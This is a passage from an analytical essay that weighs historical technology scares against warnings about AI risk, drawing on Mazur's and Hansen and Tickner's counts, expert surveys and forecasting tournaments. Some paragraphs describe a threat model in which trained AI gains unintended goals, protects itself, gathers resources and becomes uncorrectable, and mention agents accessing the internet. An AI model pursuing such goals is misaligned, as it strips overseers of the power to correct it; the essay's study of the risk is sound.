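Mazur dealt with the delay by choosing old cases. Edward Lawless had led a team that found more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology alarmed part of the American public, and studied 45 of them in detail. The team meant the 45 to be representative but had no fixed rule for choosing them, and it left out routine accidents, workplace dangers and nearly everything to do with national security. Lawless published the results in 1977. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur took 31 of these cases, all from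 1948 to 1971, and asked what scientists had since learned about each.

Mazur judged that 18 of 31 warnings about technological risks were valid and 13 were not. The cases included the contraceptive pill, the flavouring MSG, mercury pollution, the pesticide DDT, thalidomide and asbestos, according to the announcement of his talk, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (Resources for the Future, 2004).

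So 58 per cent of the 31 warnings were right. The sample is small, and even if it had been drawn at random from a larger pool of such warnings, the share of valid ones in the pool could plausibly be anywhere between about 40 and 75 per cent. Many of the verdicts have also changed since Lawless wrote. But he chose the cases because they had been public controversies, which makes his list much better evidence than one compiled to show that people worry too much. Mazur's findings give no reason to assume that a health scare about a new technology is false.

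Mazur also asked whether people could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the time. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review by the journalist J. W. Anderson, summarises his finding that the best sign was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came up in isolation than if the news was already full of other health threats.

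Mazur found that hyped warnings were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. He counted a warning as hyped if its sources or the journalists made unusual efforts to increase the coverage. This matters to the argument from failed panics because people usually recognise a panic by how much publicity it gets. Mazur's evidence suggests that wide coverage is no reason to believe a warning or to dismiss it.

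The two signs that did work are only rough guides. Rachel Carson's attack on DDT in *Silent Spring* (1962) fails both, yet DDT did great damage to wildlife. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and a citizen, and her readers remembered two recent scares, one over weedkiller on cranberries, which Mazur counts as false, and a true one over thalidomide. Mazur also found the signs in the same 31 cases he used to show they worked. Some of the pattern may therefore be luck, and nobody can be sure until someone tries the signs on a new set of warnings.

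A larger gap is that Lawless's team started from the news, so a danger that specialists described in a journal but reporters never covered could not get onto the list. A reviewer for the magazine *Choice*, whom Mazur's publisher quotes, remarked that nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that were unheeded, unhyped and later proved true. If there were many such warnings, the share of all warnings that proved true is higher than Mazur's figure. But there must also have been many groundless worries that never reached a newspaper, and counting them would lower the share.

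### One of the thirty-one

The verdicts are harder to reach than a count of 18 and 13 suggests. *Looking Back at Fluoridation* (Mazur, 2001) examines one case at length. In 1945, American health officials began adding fluoride to the water of a few cities in a ten-year experiment to test whether it prevented tooth decay. In 1950, halfway through the experiment, the US Public Health Service recommended fluoridation for the whole country. Conservative groups protested that it was a poison and a step towards socialism, and towns that held a vote usually rejected it.

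Mazur is kinder to the protesters than Stanley Kubrick was in *Dr. Strangelove*, where a mad general starts a nuclear war over fluoride. They included respectable scientists and doctors, and Mazur calls it reckless to have promoted fluoride so early, when the evidence on safety consisted of crude comparisons between towns and examinations of children who had drunk the treated water for three or four years. The protesters were right that fluoride could stain teeth, but wrong about cancer. Mazur relies on a 1993 review for the National Research Council, which drew on more than fifty studies and found no credible evidence of a link. The best-known studies that reported a link had compared cities without properly allowing for the age of their residents, and older people get more cancer.

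That is one mistaken fear, one minor true one and a fair complaint about haste, but a tally can record only one verdict. That verdict may also have to change. Mazur cited a 1998 editorial about fluoride and rat brains as an example of partisans fitting any new result to their existing beliefs. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that children who drink water with more than 1.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre tend to have lower IQs. American towns add about half that amount, and scientists still disagree about whether the lower amount does any harm.

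Fluoridation may also explain why isolated warnings did better. Mazur found that opposition peaked in the early 1950s and in 1964, when fear of communism was strong, and again around 1970, when the new environmental movement was worried about trace poisons. The evidence about fluoride had not changed much at those times. Activists and reporters had more energy for anything that resembled the larger worry, and in such periods weak claims probably get attention along with strong ones.

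Who raises a warning can also affect how people remember it. In the mid-1950s, some Americans were protesting against fluoride in drinking water and others against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Mazur says their arguments were almost interchangeable, since both groups objected that the authorities were exposing everyone, without consent, to small doses of something dangerous in large ones. Intellectuals treated the opponents of fluoride as cranks, but not the opponents of the tests, who were mostly liberals. A list of panics based on whom educated people had laughed at would therefore include only the fluoride protest.

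### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about early warnings that governments had ignored. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake, in which governments had acted on a danger that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in a second volume in 2013. Their count had first appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, in a paper by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007).

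They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This gave them 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books and articles, including Mazur's. For each case they consulted the latest verdict of an international body such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews if there was no international one, and then the scientific journals.

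A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and there was at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the risk was absent. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain, the ozone layer, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
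| The evidence is unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones, breast implants, acrylamide in food |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Action against one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulators acted needlessly | 4 | Swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

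The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can be. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and as far as anyone knew, every previous new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for 135 million dollars to vaccinate the whole population, saying he would rather be "ahead of the curve than behind it". Forty million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was several times more common among vaccinated people, and six of the patients had died. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong given what officials knew, although one adviser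 had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, and the committee never properly discussed his idea.

The other three cases were milder. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it does not cause it in people. American regulators approved no new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation, for about twenty years, despite growing evidence that the food was safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a fungus to ruin the harvest again, but the fungus came back much weaker. Only saccharin and irradiation are straightforward examples of people fearing an invention, since swine flu was a virus and the threat to maize was a fungus.

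Because of both parts of the definition, the figure of 4 in 88 does not show that only about 5 per cent of alarms are false.

Counting only alarms that led a regulator to act leaves out some that were plainly false. In 1998 a study of twelve children suggested that the MMR vaccine, against measles, mumps and rubella, might be linked to autism. Large studies found no link, but in the meantime fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. The alarm was false and harmful, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The eleven unregulated cases can't all be counted as false alarms either, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many women serious infections.

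Regulators also filter the alarms that reach them. Hansen and Tickner themselves say that officials act slowly, that companies sue them, and that the procedures tend to guard against needless action. A court that convicts only on overwhelming evidence will jail few innocent people, even if most of the tips the police receive are wrong. Similarly, regulators who are cautious about acting could impose few needless regulations, however unreliable the warnings are.

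Requiring high confidence that there was no harm excludes many more cases, since it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". By that standard, almost every worry stays unresolved. In some cases the caution was justified. Breast implants are on their unresolved list, and regulators have since linked some types to a rare lymphoma. But the list also includes the idea that night lights cause leukaemia in children.

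In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to the original paper, Cox (2007) argues that the paper's standard for calling a risk real was looser. He thinks counting false alarms was an excellent idea but objects to the method. In his account, the paper treated regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values, and the lack of a known safe dose as a reason to call a risk real. It also treated an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin, a toxic by-product of industry, was real. He argues that a researcher using such rules could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, and would naturally find few false alarms.

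Some of the verdicts in the list support him. Hansen and Tickner class as real the risk that homocysteine, a substance in the blood, clogs the arteries, although large trials found that lowering it does little or nothing to prevent heart attacks. Other verdicts understate the risk. Hansen and Tickner class BSE, or mad cow disease, as unresolved, although its human form has killed more than 170 people in Britain and the European Environment Agency counts it among the hazards now widely known. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and published the whole list so that others could repeat the work.

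The share of false alarms among the 88 cases depends on how they are sorted. If only the four confirmed cases count, it is 5 per cent. Adding the eleven unregulated alarms makes it 17 per cent, and adding every unresolved case makes it 53 per cent. Counting everything not classed as a real risk makes it 68 per cent, and accepting Cox's criticism would push it higher still. A share that could be anywhere from 5 to 68 per cent or more is no use as a base rate. Even if everyone agreed on the verdicts, it would be a poor one, because the list is made up of cases that somebody had called false alarms and leaves out hazards such as thalidomide, which nobody had.

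For the same reason, Hansen and Tickner have not established their larger claim that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. They counted false alarms under a strict definition but did not count ignored warnings. The agency's volumes contain many ignored warnings because its editors looked for them, much as others looked for panics.

The review does show that lists like the ones that support premise (3) can include true warnings. People who wanted examples of needless fear nominated second-hand smoke, acid rain and PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Even if Cox is right about half of the 28 risks that Hansen and Tickner call real, about one in six of the alleged false alarms was a true warning. A defender who takes examples from such a list without checking them is likely to include some true warnings.

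### Warnings that people heeded

A true warning can get onto a list of panics because people acted on it, as happened with the nitrites in the table. Manufacturers add nitrites to bacon and ham to prevent botulism, a rare and often deadly form of food poisoning. In the 1970s American scientists worried because nitrites can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. A ban would have brought back the danger of botulism, so in 1978 regulators instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of inspections, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines, and according to Hansen and Tickner the amount of nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level. Two critics of health scares later called the alarm over nitrites one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent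 times, a claim they could make partly because producers had changed how they made bacon.

If people judge warnings only by whether the disaster arrived, the more persuasive a warner is, the less accurate they will look. Someone who was always right and always heeded would appear to have been wrong every time. But anyone whose prediction fails can also claim that the warning prevented the disaster. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, an investigator needs evidence of what would have happened if nobody had acted.

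That evidence is good in the case of the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Johnson & Johnson took CFCs out of its aerosols in 1977, eight years before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased the gases out. Most people never noticed any harm. A 1994 book on environmental scares included the ozone layer, so it became one of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases.

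But scientists had measured the hole, found the chlorine compounds responsible inside it, and later watched the ozone begin to recover as the gases declined. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing, and found that about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. That figure depends on a model and on an assumption about how many CFCs industry would have made, but the danger was already evident from the hole, which appeared before the treaty.

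The year 2000 computer problem is much less clear. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would mistake 2000 for 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent around 300 billion dollars on repairs. When 1 January 2000 passed without widespread failures, many people decided that the problem had been a hoax.

The Y2K bug caused real failures. In the 1990s a greengrocer near Detroit sued the maker of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for the risk of Down's syndrome. People dispute how bad things would have been without the huge effort to fix the bug. Italy and South Korea started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but they also had few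 problems. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin conclude that much of the money was wasted, and that it would have been cheaper to fix most systems when they failed. Defenders of the effort reply that the countries that started late relied less on old custom-built programs, and could use repairs that software suppliers had already made.

Both sides can explain why Italy was fine. Deciding between them would require comparing similar firms with similar systems, some repaired and some not, and few firms wanted to go without repairs. The warning was probably right about the fault and too pessimistic about the consequences, but nobody knows by how much. An honest list would leave the case unresolved, though lists often include it as a plain false alarm.

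### The harms in the counts

Even if a perfect list showed that most warnings were false, and that the next one was therefore probably false, people might still be right to act on it. If one airport passenger in 10,000 carries a weapon and a scanner wrongly flags 2 per cent of the unarmed passengers, it will produce about 200 false alarms for every weapon it finds. Guards still search the flagged bags, because a search takes a few minutes and a missed weapon could kill many people. How many false alarms people should accept depends on the burden of responding and the harm from ignoring a true warning, and that harm could be far greater for a pandemic than for saccharin.

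The counts cover only a narrow range of those harms. Mazur's cases and nearly all of Hansen and Tickner's concern illness, injury or damage to nature. In the debates Mazur describes, people feared even the fallout from nuclear tests as a slow poison rather than as a threat to everyone's survival. People who warn about AI therefore can't use his 58 per cent to claim that warnings of human extinction are more often right than wrong. His cases undermine the claim that warnings about technology nearly always fail, but they don't show how often warnings of ruin prove right. His method could not produce that rate, since he counted a warning as valid only after scientists had spent decades studying the people harmed.

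## Whether warnings about AI are a panic or an expert risk assessment

Premise (4) is that AI is relevantly like the inventions people feared in the past. One possible likeness is in the warnings. Andreessen calls the fear of AI a moral panic, and if he is right, it resembles the alarm over coffee. But the warnings look more like the one about the ozone layer if they come from people who study AI systems and can explain how the harm would happen.

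### How a panic unfolds

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave "moral panic" its standard meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied the aftermath of scuffles among young Mods and Rockers at Clacton, Essex, at Easter 1964. In his model, a group or event first comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. Newspapers report it in an exaggerated, stereotyped form, and editors, clergy and politicians condemn it. Recognised experts then offer a diagnosis and a cure, and the authorities take new powers. Finally, the trouble fades, goes underground or gets worse. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) applies the model to AI, adding that the new powers often outlast the scare and that the blame usually falls on a "folk devil", a marginal group that stands in for larger troubles.

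The psychologist Amy Orben described a similar pattern for technology in a 2020 article, *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*. One of her examples is the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who reported in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were badly addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben's cycle begins when a new technology becomes popular and people worry about its effects on the vulnerable, usually the young. Politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to investigate it. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with basic questions, such as how many hours children spend on the new one. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by then the public is worrying about something newer. Orben criticises this failure to build on earlier research, but she doesn't conclude that radio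 or smartphones were harmless.

In both models experts take part in the panic, so the fact that some of the people warning about AI are professors does not settle whether their alarm is a panic. The usual definition also requires the alarm to be out of proportion to the harm. Cohen could check this at Clacton, where the damage came to a few hundred pounds, but nobody can check it for a future harm. Anyone who calls the alarm about AI a panic in this sense has already decided that the danger is small, and can't use the word as evidence that it is.

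Parts of the recent alarm do follow Cohen's script. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced online that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and wrote that the developers of AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. His posts soon dominated headlines and cable news, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Other insiders joined in, and Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) described growing alarm within the industry. A month later, Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted the government to make sure that it stays under human control.

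Other parts of the panic pattern don't fit AI. Specialists were involved early. In 1965, long before AI was a popular product, the British mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. The public also expects less harm than specialists do, at least on one 2026 question about how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage. Members of the public typically said 35 per cent, and AI experts 62 per cent.

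The end of Orben's cycle fits better, because research on controlling AI may well arrive too late to guide policy. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the tools to slow AI development deliberately. But slow research is a problem whether the danger is real or imaginary.

### Four marks of an expert assessment

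Suppose a structural engineer who has inspected balconies for twenty years warns a landlord that one could fall. She points to the rusted bolts, estimates a one in five chance that they will give way this winter, and names a load test that could prove her wrong. A tenant who says the balcony feels funny may also be right, but he gives the landlord much less to check.

Many of those who warn about AI clearly know the technology. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Paul Christiano helped to develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Mazur found that warnings from scientists at recognised institutions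 were true more often than others, which counts slightly in favour of those warning about AI. But he meant warnings that came out of ordinary research, and the most prominent ones about AI came through social media posts and open letters. People who know how to train a model also don't necessarily know how a society would respond to one that misbehaved.

People who warn about AI do describe a mechanism. Companies use AI to build better AI, which then builds something better again. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks this process has become plausible now that the best systems can program, do research and work coherently for long periods. Two academic economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), explain in *The Economics of p(doom)* why the result might be dangerous. Training may leave a system with goals its makers did not intend. A system with almost any open-ended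 goal has reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help it to reach the goal. Competition meanwhile pushes people to hand over more of their decisions to AI. Once the system controls enough, nobody can correct it, so its makers have to get the goals right at the first attempt.

Critics can dispute each of these steps, which they could not do with a vague fear of machines. But the mechanism is much less exact than the one for ozone depletion, whose reactions chemists could measure in a laboratory. Conitzer himself argues that there is still no clear framework for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out.

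In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the 209 conclusions they found about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. Pessimists and optimists rarely disagreed about present facts, but they differed over causes and forecasts, such as how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast's guests aren't a fair sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues don't judge whose reasoning is sound. Still, a moral panic is supposed to be about threatened values, and in their comparison of LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can keep such a system safe for ever, both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

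One premise attributed to LeCun is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough in history. His case about AI's mechanism therefore relies partly on the argument from failed panics. That part of his case would fail if countermeasures didn't follow for AI, perhaps because the first serious failure left nobody able to respond.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites three estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, all from people who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend), puts it at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Geoffrey Irving puts it at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *The AI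 Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent (LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Yampolskiy). Such wide disagreement is not reassuring, and it would be a mistake to conclude from it that AI is safe.

The warnings do worst on the last criterion. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute Hubinger's figure, which is the problem Mueller complained of in such forecasts. Williams's forecast of 70 per cent within three years is easier to test, because it will look poor in 2029 if nobody has slowed development and everyone is alive. But if a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. People can check the earlier steps of the mechanism, such as how fast AI improves and whether it does serious damage on a smaller scale.

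### What the surveys found

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 with a few hundred specialists in AI, economics and policy. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population died within a five-year period.

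Experts' estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of such a disaster by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow and AI remained a capable assistant. The figure rose to 10 per cent if progress was rapid and AI matched the best people at mental and physical work. The corresponding figures for 2030 were 0.08 and 1 per cent. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all such risk this century to AI, and the rest to war, pandemics and all other causes. These figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction, because a disaster could meet the threshold and leave seven billion people alive.

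The standard figure for extinction comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Some of them were asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. The question also covers outcomes in which everyone survives but people no longer run the world, so the figure is not purely an estimate of extinction.

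Fewer than one in five of the researchers contacted for the survey took part, and critics suspect that worried people were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part and objected to the framing of the questions. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, responds in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four ways and got a median of 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. This addresses the objection about wording better than the concern about who replied.

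The figure can vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50 per cent when the organisers of a public event at Harvard put a slightly altered version of the question to their audience. That result does not represent the view of the American public.

Panels of specialists also disagree. The 272 experts in a study described by MIT Sloan put catastrophic risks from AI far above the level that risk managers usually tolerate. They rated each risk anonymously in three rounds in late 2025 and read one another's reasons between rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years is intolerable under many frameworks. The Institute's panel put the chance by 2030 at a tenth of that, even with rapid progress. Some of the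 gap probably comes from different definitions of catastrophe, since most risk managers would use the word for events that kill far fewer than a tenth of humanity.

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that existential threat was not their main concern. This is compatible with the median of 5 per cent, because a researcher can put the risk at 5 per cent and still worry more about something else. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. Someone could want that because of jobs or cyberattacks, so we can't infer a probability of existential catastrophe from it.

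### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a slower exercise than a survey, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were superforecasters and half were experts in AI, biology, nuclear war or climate. According to *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with fellow superforecasters or fellow experts and revised their forecasts. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of argument, and finally showed everyone the reasoning of the other teams. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

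The organisers awarded prizes for accurate short-term forecasts. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to award prizes, so for the distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (over 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |
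| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The first two rows compare the superforecasters with about thirty AI experts. The last two, from the organisers' summary in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, include the experts in every field. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of discussion had not closed the gap.

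One explanation is that the experts knew more. Another is that people who already fear AI choose to work on its risks. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A third is that superforecasters are good at starting from how often something has happened before, which suits elections and ceasefires. Human extinction has never happened, and how much that tells us about the risk is one of the questions in dispute.

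Very small probabilities are also hard to state. When researchers asked the public to estimate the risk of extinction, the median was 5 per cent in one format and one in 15 million in another. Superforecasters handle small probabilities better than most people, but nobody has much practice with ones this small.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the outcomes that occurred, and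 the experts 24.6 per cent.

The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on green technology. They had expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to 3.50 dollars a kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters had expected 4.50. The actual price was 7.50. Experts may expect too much progress in whatever they study, in which case they were right about AI partly because AI was the field that surged. Over all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change.

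The Institute had hoped that participants' accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It didn't, because accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk participants expected. The most and least worried participants had also largely agreed about the next few years, so near-term outcomes could not do much to show which group forecast better.

Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts for engineered viruses, where the gap is even wider, and leans towards the superforecasters. For AI, that choice looks harder to defend after the Olympiad result, since forecasters who underestimate how fast AI improves may also underestimate what it might do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, both groups have since raised their expectations of AI's effect on society.

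### Reasons not to defer

A reader might reasonably refuse to adopt any of these numbers. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10 per cent rests on no data, although the number makes it sound as if it does. Unlike an insurer's figure for house fires, which comes from counting houses, Hubinger's reflects how confident he feels. Such figures are also easily misreported, as when Shendruk's own article describes his estimate as applying by 2030, though he wrote "within the next decade".

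Repetition can also make a number look better supported than it is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than human experts give. The models learned from overlapping collections of text in which people repeat the same few estimates, so their agreement probably adds almost no evidence. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who read one another's posts.

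These are good reasons not to treat 5 or 10 per cent as a measurement, and they apply equally to LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 per cent. Someone who rejects the experts' numbers still has to decide how worried to be, and since the lack of data does not favour a low answer over a high one, they have to look at the reasons behind the estimates.

### The inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix question the warners' motives. They accept that the fear of AI resembles a moral panic but argue that the usual roles are reversed. In Cohen's model, outsiders with a cause denounce a marginal group, the folk devil. With AI, they say, the leading voices are the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the AI companies, and the folk devil is an imaginary, superhuman version of those companies' own products. Saying that a technology could destroy civilisation implies that it is powerful, and therefore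 valuable.

They think the companies also gain in other ways. Licences and safety rules cost a small rival more than a large firm. Talk of a future machine escaping control draws attention away from the electricity, water, labour and copied work that present systems depend on. It can also make an ordinary corporate failure seem mysterious. They cite a July 2026 incident in which agents built by OpenAI accessed the internet to examine data on the platform Hugging Face. In their view, people treated a security lapse as an unpredictable quirk of the machines.

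Some of this is plausible, and a company can benefit from a warning whether or not it is sincere. But their account departs from Cohen on both the accusers and the accused, the two features that made his model recognisable, so their use of the word "panic" now rests mainly on the claim that the fear is exaggerated. Their evidence also fits poorly with the claim that companies frighten people to distract them from problems such as data centres and threats to workers, because the public is still concerned about both. They describe opposition to data centres as one of the most bipartisan issues in the 2026 American midterm elections, and report that cities, states and whole countries are halting construction. In the Associated Press poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control.

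The alarm about AI does not seem to be mainly marketing, because people with nothing to sell share it. Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating the risk as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, but Bengio was a professor in Montreal and Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Growiec and Prettner, who work at universities in Warsaw and Vienna with a grant from Poland's public research funder, call current investment in AI safety alarmingly low. Their result is weaker evidence than it looks, because they mostly calculate how much it would be worth paying to avoid a risk rather than how large the risk is. Some people outside the companies also have a stake, since researchers at safety charities depend on donors who think the danger is serious.

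Some sceptics of AI risk also have a stake in the debate. Andreessen's firm and LeCun's start-up would both lose out if governments restricted AI. Dismissing everyone with a stake would exclude many participants, including the best-known sceptics.

Giving something up for a belief is better evidence of sincerity than words. Coxon gave up his job, and wrote that executives usually tone their fears down in public "to sound sensible", the opposite of what Luccioni and LaCroix's thesis predicts. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* gave up much less, although they asked the US government to help build tools that could slow their own employers. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported doubts about the companies' calls for a slowdown, and an accusation from China that the calls were a Cold War tactic.

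An AI company would give stronger evidence that its warnings are sincere if it slowed its own work. For example, it could delay training its next model for several weeks to work on safety. If its rivals carried on, the delay might hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, but the company could still lose customers by releasing its model late.

The delay's small benefit to the world would not make it insincere, because sincerity is judged by how much the company gives up. The company might give up little if it continued smaller research projects during the delay and the announcement earned it favourable attention. Even an expensive delay would only make it less likely that the company's fears were advertising. It would be almost no evidence that the fears were correct, because sincere people can make expensive mistakes.

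### Real dangers and mistaken experts

The alarm over AIDS in the 1980s had nearly every feature of Cohen's model. Newspapers wrote of a "gay plague", gay men became the folk devils, and frightened parents kept their children away from a school in Indiana because one pupil was infected. Much of this was cruel and ill-informed, yet the virus has killed more than 40 million people. The officials who planned for swine flu in 1976 had relevant knowledge and could point to a known mechanism, but their alarm proved false.

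So defenders of the argument from failed panics can't establish premise (4) by pointing to headlines and frightened voters, and the warners' qualifications don't refute it. Anyone who dismissed the danger only because the alarm looked like hysteria no longer has that reason. Other evidence may still support a low estimate of the risk, since experts have also predicted catastrophes that didn't happen. The warners still have to show that each step from a capable machine to the death of the population is likely.

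## How much a run of safe outcomes can prove

Suppose the argument's defenders are right about the first three premises: people feared fifty earlier inventions, none led to disaster, and the fifty are a fair sample. "Disaster" here has to mean ruin, because printing and railways plainly caused lesser harms. We still have to work out how much fifty safe cases should reassure us about the next one.

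### Counting safe cases

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what is now called the rule of succession. Under this rule, the chance of disaster in the next case after n safe ones is 1/(n + 2). That is about 4.5 per cent after 20 safe cases, 2 per cent after 50 and 1 per cent after 100.

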